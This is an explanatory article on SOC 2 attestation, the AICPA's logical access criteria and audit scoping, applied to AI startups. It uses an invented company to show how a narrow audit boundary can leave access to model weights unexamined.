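# SOC 2 access controls and compliance automation at AI startups

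## What a SOC 2 report is and who writes each part

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls over the systems it uses for its customers. A service company is any firm that takes in other firms' data or work, such as a cloud host, a payroll processor, or a startup that sells access to an AI model. The accountant, called the "service auditor", judges the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and signs an opinion. The largest group of security criteria covers who can log in to which system and who can reach which data, together known as access. Many startups prepare for the audit with an automation platform, which is software that connects to a company's systems and collects evidence for the auditor.

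### Why customers ask for one

A company that outsources work to a vendor remains responsible for it. Chris Halterman described the problem this creates in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), when he chaired the AICPA task force responsible for this kind of reporting. A customer can sometimes check a vendor from outside, for instance by comparing the vendor's mailing statistics with its own postage bills, but often it can't. A health care provider that outsources the analysis of patient outcomes has little means of observing how the vendor protects patients' privacy. If the provider asks, the vendor may send a list of controls, but the vendor chose what to list and no outsider has checked it.

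A bank that wants to run contracts through an AI startup's model will usually ask the startup for a SOC 2 report. SOC 2 engagements rose by almost half in two years, according to a 2020 survey of accounting firms cited by the AICPA. Hicks and Dettloff (2025), in *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, call the reports an essential business requirement for many service companies. Many companies commission one because a contract with a business partner requires it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, so some of them want the document more than the auditor's findings.

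The AICPA introduced SOC reports in 2011. Before that, accountants reported on vendors under SAS 70, a standard the AICPA had adopted about 18 years earlier, according to ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011). SAS 70 was meant for controls that affect a customer's financial statements, but some companies misused it to cover data unrelated to finance, as Accounting Today's *AICPA Offers Guidance on Next Generation of SAS 70* described when the replacement came out. The AICPA replaced it with three reports. SOC 1 covers controls that affect financial statements, SOC 2 covers security and related matters, and SOC 3 is a short version for the public. SOC originally stood for "Service Organization Control", but the AICPA now uses "System and Organization Controls".

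### An opinion, and no certificate

SOC 2 is an attestation, in which a company makes a claim about its own controls and an accountant examines the claim and gives an opinion on it. This differs from a certification such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, in which a body checks an organization against a standard and grants a certificate. The notes to an interview with Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, in the Journal of Accountancy (2026) emphasize the difference, and the magazine's article on "fast and easy" reports adds that accountants never use the word "compliance" in a SOC 2 examination. "SOC 2 certified" and "SOC 2 compliant" are marketing phrases. The AICPA does not approve the company. The opinion is one accounting firm's signed judgment, and its worth depends on what the firm examined and how well.

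### The criteria

The AICPA sorts its criteria into five categories, which it defines in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020):

- **Security:** protection of information and systems against unauthorized access, unauthorized disclosure and damage.
- **Availability:** whether systems are up and usable as the company has promised. The category sets no minimum level of performance.
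- **Processing integrity:** whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized.
- **Confidentiality:** protection of whatever the company has designated as confidential, which can include trade secrets, from its creation to its disposal.
- **Privacy:** the handling of personal information only, from notice and consent through to deletion.

Security is the only mandatory category of criteria in a SOC 2 report. Management can choose whether to add the others, as *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains from an audit firm's perspective. An AI startup can therefore have a good SOC 2 report in which the auditor reached no conclusion under the confidentiality or privacy criteria.

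The security criteria also go by the name "common criteria", because they apply in every category. They come in nine groups:

- **CC1, control environment:** integrity, board oversight, competent staff and accountability.
- **CC2, communication and information:** getting reliable information to the people inside and outside who need it.
- **CC3, risk assessment:** setting objectives and working out what could defeat them, fraud included.
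- **CC4, monitoring:** checking whether controls work and reporting the ones that don't.
- **CC5, control activities:** choosing controls and writing them into policies and procedures.
- **CC6, logical and physical access:** deciding who can reach systems, data and premises.
- **CC7, system operations:** spotting weaknesses and attacks, responding and recovering.
- **CC8, change management:** authorizing, testing and approving changes to software and infrastructure.
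- **CC9, risk mitigation:** preparing for disruption and managing the risks that vendors bring.

The first five groups of common criteria restate the 17 principles of COSO, a general framework for internal control. About half of the 33 common criteria in a security examination therefore concern how management runs the company, and eight concern access.

### Criterion, point of focus and control

The AICPA mostly lets companies decide what to do about things like passwords. There are three layers, and the company writes the last one.

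When a new engineer needs an account on the servers where a startup runs its model, the *criterion* that applies is CC6.2. It requires the company to achieve an outcome, which is that new users are authorized before they get credentials and lose them once the authorization ends. The AICPA lists *points of focus* under the criterion, which are notes on what to consider. One of them, which Cloudaware's *CC6.2-1 Creates Access Credentials to Protected Information Assets* reproduces in its 2022 wording, is that credentials should be based on authorization from the system's owner or custodian. The *control* is the startup's own description of what it does, which might be "The head of engineering approves a ticket before anyone creates a production account."

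Another startup might write that every engineer gets a production account on their first day, under a role that the chief technology officer approved once. An auditor could find that either control satisfies CC6.2, even though the two companies would give very different numbers of people access to their production servers.

Points of focus don't close that gap, because a company doesn't have to meet every point and the auditor doesn't have to assess each one. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the AICPA revised the points in 2022 without changing the criteria. In the revised points on access, the AICPA encourages companies to consider contractors, vendors and service accounts (logins used by software rather than a person) as well as employees.

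The company also has some choice in the standard it is examined against. Many criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and in a SOC 2 examination those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers, plus what its systems must do to keep those commitments. The commitments come from contracts, service agreements and public statements. A startup that has promised its customers little about who can see their data is therefore held to a less demanding standard.

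### Type I and Type II

In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the tests and their results. Halterman wrote in the Journal of Accountancy that well-designed controls can meet the criteria if they operate effectively, while controls that operate effectively do meet them.

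A Type I report as of March 1 would show that the startup had the ticket rule on that date and that the auditor thought it adequate, but not whether anyone followed it. For a Type II report covering March to August, the auditor would look at accounts the startup created in those months and check for the approvals.

Management picks the period the report covers. Halterman noted in 2011 that there was no generally accepted minimum, only the expectation that the period be long enough for the auditor to form an opinion and for customers to find the report useful. The length matters a good deal at a small company, because a startup that hired one engineer in three months can show its auditor only one new account.

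### The parts of the report

The AICPA's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report* (2025) lists five parts. Some auditors put them in a different order, and the fifth is optional.

| Part | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The service auditor | What the auditor examined, over what dates and categories, and the conclusion |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signed claim that the description is accurate and the controls were sound |
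| System description | The company | The services, systems, people and data that the report covers, and the commitments to customers |
| Controls, tests and results | The company writes the controls; the auditor writes the tests and results | Each control, what the auditor did to test it, and any exceptions (Type II only for tests and results) |
| Other information | The company | Extra material, often replies to exceptions |

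By page count, much of a typical SOC 2 report is the company's own account of itself. According to the AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, the auditor gives an opinion on the same matters that management asserts: that the description presents the system as the company built it, that the controls were suitably designed and, in a Type II report, that they operated effectively. But management decides which services the description covers, so an accurate description may still leave out something a customer cares about.

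The startup and the auditor both write the fourth part. In the ticket example, the startup writes the sentence about the head of engineering. Next to it, the auditor writes something like "inspected the tickets for a sample of new accounts", followed by either "no exceptions noted" or a description of what went wrong. A customer who wants to know about access will learn most from this part, because it is the only one that puts the startup's claims beside the auditor's evidence.

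The last part deserves the least weight because the reader has only the company's word for it. Strike Graph's *Demystifying the SOC 2 report* describes it as management's response to exceptions, and a company may well use it to explain that it has since fixed a problem. For the related Type 1 report, the title of the AICPA's *Illustrative Type 1 Service Auditor’s Report and Management’s Assertion* describes such material as "not covered by the service auditor's report".

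### Four opinions, and why a clean one can sit beside exceptions

An auditor can reach one of four conclusions. An *unqualified*, or clean, opinion means the auditor found the description fair and the controls suitable and, in a Type II report, effective. The other three are modified opinions, whose formal definitions come from financial auditing. The standard wording is in *AS 3105*, from the PCAOB, the US regulator for audits of listed companies. A *qualified* opinion is favorable "except for" some matter that the auditor names. An *adverse* opinion means the auditor concluded that the claim as a whole does not hold. In a *disclaimer*, the auditor gives no opinion, usually for lack of evidence. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide has a model for this case, *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination*.

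The main difference between a qualified and an adverse opinion is whether the problems are what the standards call "pervasive". *AU-C 705 Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* defines pervasive effects on financial statements as those that extend beyond specific items or affect a substantial share of the whole.

An exception is less serious than any of these. It is a case in which a control did not work as the company said it did. If the auditor samples ten new production accounts and finds one with no approved ticket, the auditor must record it. But the opinion is on whether the controls together gave reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments under the criteria, and reasonable assurance allows for some error. *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* sets out the standard wording, which is that the conclusion holds "in all material respects". If the startup's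 next access review caught the account and a manager confirmed that the engineer needed it, the auditor may well decide that CC6.2 held and sign a clean opinion, with the exception listed later in the report. If six of the ten accounts had lacked tickets and no review had caught them, a qualified opinion would be more likely. If similar failures occurred across the company's controls, the opinion might be adverse, and if the startup could not produce its records, the auditor might have to disclaim an opinion.

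These failures often involve access. EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* describes a survey of more than 2,000 SOC reports in which 40% of the deviations in SOC 2 reports involved logical access. The surveyed reports supported customers' financial audits in 2024 and 2025, so they probably skew toward vendors larger than a typical AI startup. The figure is a share of deviations, so it doesn't show how many reports had any. Still, it suggests that a customer who reads only the opinion page will miss a good deal about access.

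### What the public gets to see

The auditor restricts the use of a SOC 2 report to parties who know enough about the system to interpret the report correctly, mainly customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. In 2011, the reason for this restriction was the risk that other readers would misunderstand the report.

A SOC 3 report is the public counterpart to a SOC 2 report, and the company may post it on its website. It gives an auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked but leaves out the auditor's tests and their results, so readers can't see any exceptions. Halterman warned at the launch that it would often have too little detail for a customer's needs. It may be the only source available to an outsider who wants to know who can access an AI company's models.

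A visitor learns even less from a SOC badge on a company's website. According to the AICPA's *SOC Logos for Service Organizations* (2026), any service company with a SOC 1, SOC 2 or SOC 3 report from a licensed accountant may use the general SOC logo, so the logo doesn't show that the report was about security. Probo, a compliance vendor, summarizes the conditions in *Are you allowed to put SOC 2 logo on website* (2026). The company must register with the AICPA, must not have received a modified opinion, and must take the logo down if 12 months pass without a new report. Probo also thinks that many companies skip the registration, because until recently nobody was checking. Even when a company follows the rules, a visitor can't tell from the badge whether the report was Type I or Type II, which categories and systems it covered, or what exceptions the auditor found.

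## What the logical access criteria ask for

The AICPA's eight access criteria, each a sentence or two long, form the group CC6. "Logical" access means access through software, such as a login or a key that a program uses, rather than through a door. CC6.1 is about the barriers around a company's systems and data, CC6.2 is about who gets an account, and CC6.3 is about what each account can do. These three cover most of what a customer would want to know about who can reach an AI startup's models. The other five deal with premises, discarded hardware, outside attackers, the movement of data and malicious software.

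### CC6.1: barriers around protected assets

CC6.1 requires a company to control access to its "protected information assets" to guard them against security events. The company has to identify which assets need protection and allow access only to people and programs that have proved who they are and have permission.

In the 2020 printing of the criteria, the AICPA listed ten points of focus here. The first is that the company should identify, inventory and classify its information assets. Several others concern logins and permissions, for software as well as for people. The AICPA also suggests network segmentation, or dividing a network so that someone who breaks into one part can't reach the rest, and keeping track of the places where outsiders connect. Two points cover encryption and encryption keys. Another is that the company should authorize a new server or program before giving it credentials,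 and remove those credentials when it is no longer in use.

The inventory of information assets matters most for an AI startup, because the company can't restrict access to something it has forgotten it holds. The AICPA's examples of these assets include software and stored data, so model weights qualify. But the company writes the inventory itself. If it lists its customer database and source code but omits the storage that holds the weights, the auditor may find good controls on the database and code and never examine the weights.

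A startup could meet CC6.1 with a control like this: "Only the infrastructure role and the model-serving software can read the storage that holds customer data and model weights. People take on the role through single sign-on with a second factor, and the software uses credentials that expire within an hour." Single sign-on is one company login that opens many systems. The control names the assets and covers both people and software, and an auditor can check each part against the actual settings.

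The SANS Institute, a security training organization, offers a sample control for CC6.1 that requires multifactor authentication for every user of Amazon's cloud service AWS who has a console password. Multifactor authentication means a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The control would be much weaker on its own, because scripts and programs often connect to AWS with an access key, which is a separate credential from the console password. Anyone who found such a key in a shared code repository might be able to download the weights without a second proof of identity. The SANS Institute lists this control as the first of fifteen, so it clearly didn't intend this one to satisfy CC6.1 alone. A startup that followed it perfectly but wrote no other controls under CC6.1 would only appear to have met the criterion.

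### CC6.2: who gets an account, and when they lose it

Under CC6.2, a company must authorize users before giving them credentials and remove those credentials when their access is no longer authorized. Both duties cover internal and external users "whose access is administered by the entity". That includes a contractor with an account on the startup's servers, but generally not a customer's employee if the customer's own administrator adds and removes its users.

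The three points of focus cover authorization by the system's owner or custodian, who at a startup might be the head of infrastructure, periodic review of who holds credentials, and removal of access. The AICPA reworded the third in 2022. The older version called for removing access when "an individual" no longer required it. Under the newer one, which Cloudaware's *CC6.2-3 Prevents the Use of Credentials When No Longer Valid* reproduces, companies should have a way to "disable, destroy, or otherwise prevent the use" of credentials that are no longer valid. This wording also fits a key that belongs to no particular person.

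The ticket rule for new production accounts would meet the first duty. For the second, the startup might write: "When someone leaves, the personnel system opens a task listing every account and key the person held, and the head of infrastructure disables each one within one business day."

Disabling a departing employee's single sign-on account on the last day is enough only if single sign-on is the only way in. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Revocation of security access required within 24 hours of major employment change* warns state departments about this shortcut and tells them to remove access to applications, networks, data repositories and remote connections as well. An engineer at an AI startup may have a key stored directly on a training server, a database password that several people share, or an account with an outside tool that nobody connected to the company login. If the startup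 disables only the single sign-on account, its records would show that access was removed promptly even though some former engineers could still get in.

### CC6.3: what each account can do

Under CC6.3, a company grants, changes and removes access to data and software based on people's roles and responsibilities or the design of the system. It does so "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties". Least privilege means each person or program has only the access its work requires. Segregation of duties means splitting a sensitive task between people. For instance, an engineer who changes the permissions on model storage can't also approve the change.

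The phrase "giving consideration to" weakens the duty a good deal, because the company has to consider least privilege but the AICPA doesn't set a level it must reach. This is sensible for very small companies. A startup with four employees may consider segregation of duties, decide it doesn't have enough people, and have a founder read the activity logs instead. But a startup with forty might decide that all 25 of its engineers need full production access in case something breaks at night. An auditor could question that decision but couldn't point to a numerical limit in CC6.3.

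CC6.3 also covers people who change jobs inside the company. An engineer who moves from infrastructure to product design still needs an account, so there is no reason to close it under CC6.2, but the company should remove its infrastructure permissions under CC6.3. Otherwise, people who stay a long time and change roles tend to accumulate access.

Two of the four points of focus repeat owner authorization and removal, but for permissions instead of credentials. The other two are role-based access control and a periodic review of roles and rules. In role-based access control, the company attaches permissions to a role such as "support" and then assigns people to the role. The AICPA says this is meant to keep incompatible functions apart.

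Suppose a startup has separate roles for support, product engineering and infrastructure, and only the infrastructure role can read model weights or customers' prompts. The head of infrastructure approves every change to that role, and each quarter compares its permissions and members with what the work requires. That would comfortably meet CC6.3. Another startup might also write that it grants access by role, but have a single role called "engineer" with administrator rights over everything. Once a year the chief technology officer confirms that everyone with the role is an engineer, so neither the role nor the review restricts anyone's access.

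### Where access review appears

In an access review, someone goes through the current list of accounts and permissions and removes what nobody needs. The AICPA mentions the practice in three places under CC6, all of them points of focus:

- *Reviews Appropriateness of Access Credentials*, under CC6.2, is about people who hold credentials they shouldn't have.
- *Reviews Access Roles and Rules*, under CC6.3, is about what the roles and rules allow, and who benefits from them.
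- *Reviews Physical Access*, under CC6.4, is about whether people's physical access fits their jobs.

CC6.1 has no point of focus on review, and the word "review" does not appear in the text of any of the eight criteria. A company could therefore, in principle, meet CC6.2 and CC6.3 without reviews, for instance if all access expired every evening and a manager had to renew it. A startup whose accounts never expire would find it much harder to persuade an auditor that, without reviews, it still removes unneeded access.

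The AICPA uses "periodic" or "periodically" in all three places and doesn't specify an interval. By contrast, PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, sets an interval of six months, according to *User Access Review*, a guide by the consultancy Petronella Technology Group.

An annual review can also miss the observation period. If a startup reviews access every January and its Type II report covers March to May, the auditor has no review to test. The AICPA addressed this problem when it updated its guide for auditors in 2022. *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* (2023), a slide deck from the accounting firm BDO, lists what auditors should weigh when a periodic control last ran before the period began, including how significant the control is and how well it has worked.

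The points of focus also give little detail on what a reviewer should do, so a manager who scrolls through a list once a year and types "approved" has arguably carried out a periodic review. The accounting firm Frazier & Deeter recommends in *8 Steps to Implementing Streamlined, Audit-Ready User Access Reviews* that companies run a second report after the review to confirm that the access marked for removal is gone. Schellman, another audit firm, advises companies to keep a record of the dates, the reviewers' names and the names of users who had inappropriate access.

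### Outside attackers, copied data and malicious software

CC6.4 covers physical access to places such as offices and data centers. CC6.5 requires a company to keep protecting old hardware until the data on it can no longer be readily recovered.

CC6.6 covers threats from outside the system's boundaries. Its points of focus include firewalls and intrusion detection, limits on the activities allowed through a communication channel, and extra authentication for people who log in from outside. For a startup that sells access to a model over the internet, the public API is one such channel.

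CC6.7 is the criterion most relevant to model theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A company meets it by restricting the "transmission, movement, and removal of information" to authorized people and processes, and by protecting the information as it moves. The AICPA suggests considering data loss prevention tools, which limit who can send data out, encryption of data in transit, and protection for laptops, phones, and removable media such as USB drives.

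A startup could address CC6.7 by encrypting all its traffic and laptop disks. This protects the data from eavesdroppers and laptop thieves, but it doesn't stop an engineer who already has permission to read the weights from sending them to a private account over an encrypted connection. To deal with that risk, the startup would have to limit where the servers holding the weights can send data, and have someone investigate unusually large transfers. It could list these measures under CC6.7, but the AICPA doesn't name them there. The word "authorized" is also a problem, because if the startup has authorized every engineer to download the weights for testing, a copy on each engineer's laptop is consistent with its own rules.

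CC6.8 requires controls that prevent unauthorized or malicious software, or detect and act on it. The AICPA's suggestions include limits on who may install software, antivirus tools, and a way to detect unexpected changes to programs and settings. AI engineers install a lot of third-party code, and a malicious package can usually do whatever the engineer who installed it can do. A failure under CC6.8 can therefore undermine well-designed access controls under CC6.3.

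### What the AICPA changed in 2022

The main effect of the 2022 revision on access was to widen the range of accounts a company should consider. In the 2020 printing, the point on reviewing roles under CC6.3 concerned "unnecessary and inappropriate individuals with access". The current wording, in Cloudaware's *CC6.3-4 Reviews Access Roles and Rules*, gives employees, contractors, vendors and business partners' staff as examples of those individuals, and adds "inappropriate system or service accounts". BDO's slides list this among six changes to note. The point on creating credentials under CC6.2 also became broader. As Cloudaware shows, companies should now authorize credentials of every type, including those for systems and software.

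CC6.1 already had a point on credentials for servers and programs in 2020, and the text in Cloudaware's *CC6.1-9 Manages Credentials for Infrastructure and Software* is identical. The AICPA's 2022 revision added a suggestion to review these machine accounts regularly as well. Reviewers tend to skip them because they have no obvious owner, according to Petronella Technology Group, although they often have the broadest permanent rights. At an AI startup, the software that loads a model onto each new server must be able to read all of the weights, so its service account can be as valuable to a thief as any engineer's login.

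The revised wording doesn't specifically mention AI agents, which now do a lot of the work at software companies. In its September 2026 guidelines, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity authority, tells organizations to manage agents' identities much like service accounts and to give each agent an identity separate from any employee's. If a startup lets a coding agent work through an engineer's own login, an access review will show only the engineer.

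The AICPA also made some smaller changes. EY reports that the points of focus now cover the recovery of devices such as laptops. This matters for remote staff, because a former employee's laptop may hold access keys, samples of customers' data or a copy of a model. EY also notes that companies should consider access controls across their whole architecture, including IT tools. At a startup, these would include the tools that build and release its software, which often have wide access to production. *Everything You Need to Know About the Revised Points of Focus*, published by the automation platform Drata, adds two examples from the revised guidance: multifactor authentication and "zero trust" designs, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's network.

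### Whether the points of focus are requirements

Accounting firms differ on whether they describe these changes as requirements. Wolf & Company writes in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* that the revised points "introduce new control requirements". BDO advises companies in one slide to plan for "the new requirements", but in another slide from the same deck it calls the points "additional activities to consider". AAFCPAs (2023) states that the points are considerations and aren't themselves criteria.

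The AICPA's text supports AAFCPAs, and Wolf & Company's phrase misdescribes the standard. Companies and auditors may skip individual points, and management may adapt or replace a point that doesn't suit the company. That passage comes from the 2020 printing, but Drata repeats it in its account of the 2022 revision.

A startup can't ignore the points of focus, though, because some of them restate what the criterion itself requires. The text of CC6.2 requires every company whose users fall under it to authorize new accounts before creating them and remove them afterwards. The text of CC6.3 includes least privilege as something to consider. The asset inventory, multifactor authentication and access reviews appear only in points of focus, but a company that omits one of them needs another way to reach the outcome. Hicks and Dettloff advise companies to use the points to decide which areas their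 reports should cover.

The points of focus are a guide, but they can turn into a checklist because it is simpler for an auditor or a software vendor to go through the whole list with every client than to argue about which points matter for each one. Colby counts more than 200 of them in the security criteria. An accounting firm may also insist on quarterly reviews before it will sign, and a startup that needs the report will probably agree. That requirement comes from the firm, so a startup with a different auditor may never face it.

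### What the criteria leave to the company

Two startups with forty employees each might make the following choices, and an auditor could conclude that both had met CC6:

| Matter | The AICPA's wording | A strict startup | A lax startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between access reviews | "Periodic", in points of focus only | Every month | Every year |
| Deadline for removing access | When access is no longer authorized | One hour, automatically | Five business days |
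| Number of people with production access | Consideration of least privilege | 3 | 25 |
| Just-in-time access | No mention | Access ends after four hours | Permanent access |
| AI models | No mention | Weights have their own role and their own storage | Weights share storage with everything else |

Under just-in-time access, nobody has permanent access to a sensitive system. A person requests access for a particular task and loses it automatically a few hours later.

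The company decides when access is "no longer authorized", which is when the duty to remove it under CC6.2 begins, and how quickly to remove it. In a point of focus under CC5.3, the criterion on policies, the AICPA suggests that staff carry out controls in a timely manner "as defined by the policies and procedures", so a startup with a five-day policy is on time if it removes access on the fifth day. Massachusetts allows its departments 24 hours. Under the Center for Internet Security's widely used Safeguard 6.2, organizations should disable accounts immediately when someone leaves or changes roles.

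CC6 doesn't mention models, which matters because the auditor judges controls against the company's commitments to its customers, and customers mostly ask for promises about their own data. The model weights belong to the startup. If it hasn't promised anyone that it will protect them, and a thief couldn't use them to get customers' data, the auditor has less reason to examine who can copy them. A startup can bring weights into the audit by adding the confidentiality category, since the AICPA notes that confidential information may include intellectual property. Some other security frameworks address weights by name.

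There is a good case for leaving so much open. The AICPA wrote the criteria for payroll processors and cloud hosts as well as AI companies, and a rule that suits one may be pointless for another. A six-monthly review would add little at a company where all access ends after four hours. A strict rule on segregation of duties could keep a company with three employees from ever getting a clean report, however careful its staff were. Open wording has also lasted well. The access criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA was able to add contractors and service accounts to the guidance in 2022 without changing that wording. Customers can also see the company's choices. A customer who sees "annually" next to the access review in a Type II report can object, or ask for more frequent reviews in the contract.

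That last argument assumes that customers read past the opinion page, where the strict startup and the lax one could look the same. The flexibility also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a startup that promises more can end up with a worse-looking report. The auditor should record an exception if a startup writes "within 24 hours" and takes 30, but may well find nothing wrong if it writes "in a timely manner" and takes four days.

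The criteria could be more specific and still be flexible, as a catalog of controls from Singapore's government technology agency shows. In GovTech Singapore's *Access Control*, the control on old accounts has blanks for the number of days after which an organization must disable them. Each organization fills in its own number, so a small company can choose a longer deadline than a bank would, but it has to choose one, and anyone who reads the completed control can see it. The AICPA could similarly ask companies to specify their review intervals and removal deadlines without setting the figures itself.

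## Deciding which systems, people and data the report covers

The access controls in a SOC 2 report apply only to what management puts in scope before the audit. METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published its full report online. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) includes a control for quarterly access reviews of "in-scope system components". METR could meet that control without reviewing the accounts on its other systems.

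### How management draws the boundary

According to the AICPA's comparison of SOC reports, a SOC 2 examination generally concerns a system that provides a service. A company may also run many systems unrelated to that service. Management chooses the services and the system before hiring an auditor. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) advises companies to base the choice on their commitments to clients and suggests discussing it with the report's intended readers first.

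Suppose a startup decides that the report will cover its contract analysis service. It writes down the main promises it has made to customers about that service, for example that it encrypts their contracts and lets only authorized staff read them. Then it works out what it uses to run the service and keep those promises. The AICPA sorts these things into five components:

- **Infrastructure:** servers, storage, networks, devices and buildings.
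- **Software:** applications, databases and operating systems.
- **People:** everyone who runs, builds, secures or uses the system, including vendors' staff.
- **Data:** what the system takes in, stores and produces.
- **Procedures:** the manual and automated steps by which the company provides the service.

METR included the servers that run its evaluations, the stores that hold the results, and the service that passes requests on to AI models. It left out developers' sandboxes, where they try out code, and all non-production accounts. Its general rule is to include whatever "directly" supports the service and exclude whatever supports it "indirectly". At a company that trains its own models, people could easily disagree about whether this rule covers training. The service couldn't exist without training, but management can call training indirect support because it may have finished months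 before a customer sends a request.

### What the company has to disclose

The AICPA's *2018 SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2025) are the benchmarks for writing and judging the system description. There are nine, and under them a company discloses:

1. the services it provides;
2. its principal commitments to customers, and what the system must do to keep them;
3. the five components;
4. significant security incidents that resulted from failed controls or broke its commitments;
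5. the trust services criteria that apply, and its controls for them;
6. the controls it expects customers to operate;
7. the vendors whose controls it depends on;
8. any criterion it considers irrelevant, and why;
9. in a Type II report, significant changes to the system during the period.

The requirements to disclose commitments and incidents were new in 2018, according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019). None of the nine criteria requires the company to list the systems it left out, so readers often have to infer them. METR's sentence about sandboxes helps readers more than the criteria require.

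EY reports that the AICPA's 2022 revision of its guidance also stressed sufficient detail about commitments and scope, and warned that pointing to a description published elsewhere is often not enough. But Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) notes that a company may word its description carefully to avoid revealing details that would create a security risk. An AI startup has a fair reason not to name the storage that holds its weights, but a vague phrase like "cloud storage" could also hide that the weights are out of scope.

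The auditor has to check the description against the real system, for instance by reading contracts and policies, questioning managers and watching staff work. Unified Compliance's *Determine the accurateness of the audit assertion's in scope system description*, a digest of the audit guidance, lists the main ways a description can mislead. The description may include a false statement, such as listing a control that nobody performs, or a boast that nobody can check, such as "world's best". It may also omit or distort information that could affect readers' decisions.

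If the auditor finds the description incomplete and management refuses to add what is missing, the auditor can treat it as materially misstated. The auditor then issues a qualified or adverse opinion with a paragraph explaining the problem, according to Linford & Co's *Risk of Material Misstatement*. Management will usually prefer to fix the description. Linford & Co also says that auditors often draft the description themselves and send it to the company to review, in which case they are judging their own draft.

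These rules protect readers against a false description of the system, but they do much less to stop a company from choosing a small system to report on. In an older edition of its guide, the AICPA told auditors to check that the description includes all major parts of the system "in the scope of the engagement". A company can pass that check by naming a small system and describing it completely.

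### Vendors the company depends on

Most startups run on someone else's servers. The AICPA calls a vendor a *subservice organization* if a company needs the vendor's controls, along with its own, to keep its commitments. The usual example is a cloud provider that secures the data center.

Management can present such a vendor in two ways. Under the *carve-out method*, it leaves the vendor's controls out of the description and the audit. It still has to disclose what the vendor does and the types of controls it expects there, as Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports* explains. Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor tests the controls at both companies, and the vendor has to supply its own description and signed assertion. A large cloud provider has little reason to let the auditor of a 40-employee startup test its controls. The carve-out method is far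 more common because it doesn't need the vendor's cooperation, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*.

METR carves out AWS and names two controls it expects there, physical security at the data centers and destruction of old hardware. It doesn't name any control over what Amazon's administrators can access through software. A reader who cares about that would have to check the SOC 2 report on AWS, which METR says it reviews every year.

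Management also decides which vendors count as subservice organizations. METR's table of software lists OpenAI as an "AI tool" and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as a source of models and datasets, alongside products like Slack. METR doesn't present either as a subservice organization. That may be right for METR, depending on what it sends them. The same choice would be harder to defend for a startup that sends customers' contracts to an outside model, because the provider can see documents the startup promised to protect.

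### Controls left to the customer

A company can also assume that its customers have certain controls of their own, which the AICPA calls *complementary user entity controls*. Sensiba's *SOC 2 Scope* gives the example of a customer managing access rights within its own organization. If a bank doesn't cancel a former employee's login to the startup's service, that person may still be able to download the bank's contracts, even though every control at the startup worked.

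When a company relies on controls at its vendors or customers, its claims depend on those controls working. Management's assertion in Automation Consultants' *A Type 2 Independent Services Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2025), for example, holds only "if" the controls it assumes at vendors and customers operated effectively throughout the period. The auditor has to judge whether the listed customer controls are complete, accurately described and necessary, so a company shouldn't be able to shift its own duties to customers by adding them to the list. METR requires no customer controls, which is plausible because only its own staff operate the platform.

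### One invented company, two boundaries

Tarnbrook is an invented AI startup with 40 staff that analyzes contracts for banks. Six infrastructure engineers run its production systems, twelve machine learning engineers train its models, and the other 22 work on the product, in sales or in administration. Tarnbrook fine-tuned a model that anyone can download, which means it trained the model further on its own examples. When the new weights are ready, its release software copies them from a storage bucket to the production servers.

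Management could draw either of these boundaries:

| Part of Tarnbrook | What it is for | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production API | Receives contracts and runs the model | Inside | Inside |
| Customer document database | Stores the contracts | Inside | Inside |
| Storage bucket | Holds every version of the fine-tuned weights | Outside | Inside |
| Rented GPU cluster | Trains the model | Outside | Inside, with the rental company's controls carved out |
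| 15 labeling contractors | Mark up public contracts as training examples | Outside | Inside |
| Outside model provider | Translates customers' foreign-language contracts | Carved out | Carved out |
| Cloud provider | Hosts the API, database and bucket | Carved out | Carved out |

Tarnbrook could get a Type II report on security for the same six months, with an unqualified opinion, under either boundary. The controls could also be worded identically. "The company reviews access to in-scope systems every quarter" would cover six people under the narrow boundary and 33 under the wide one, which adds the machine learning engineers and the contractors. The opinion pages might differ only in the system's name, "Contract Analysis API" in one report and "Contract Analysis Platform" in the other.

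Under the narrow boundary, all of the following could reach the weights without the auditor examining that access:

- **The 12 machine learning engineers**, who can download any version from the bucket.
- **The 15 contractors**, because their labeling tool runs on the cluster and uses a key that can read the whole bucket.
- **Anyone who finds a key** belonging to the labeling tool or the training software.
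- **The rental company's administrators**, who control the machines while the model trains.
- **Former staff and contractors** whose keys to the bucket or the cluster still work. Tarnbrook's access records would show how many there are, but the auditor would have no need to ask for them.
- **Two of the infrastructure engineers**, whose administrator role covers the entire cloud account. The auditor would see the role but would mainly test what it allows in production.

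The outside model provider isn't on the list because it runs its own model and never receives Tarnbrook's weights. The production servers hold a copy, and that copy is inside both boundaries. The auditor could therefore find that only six people can reach the weights in production, even though at least 27 others can read an identical file in the bucket.

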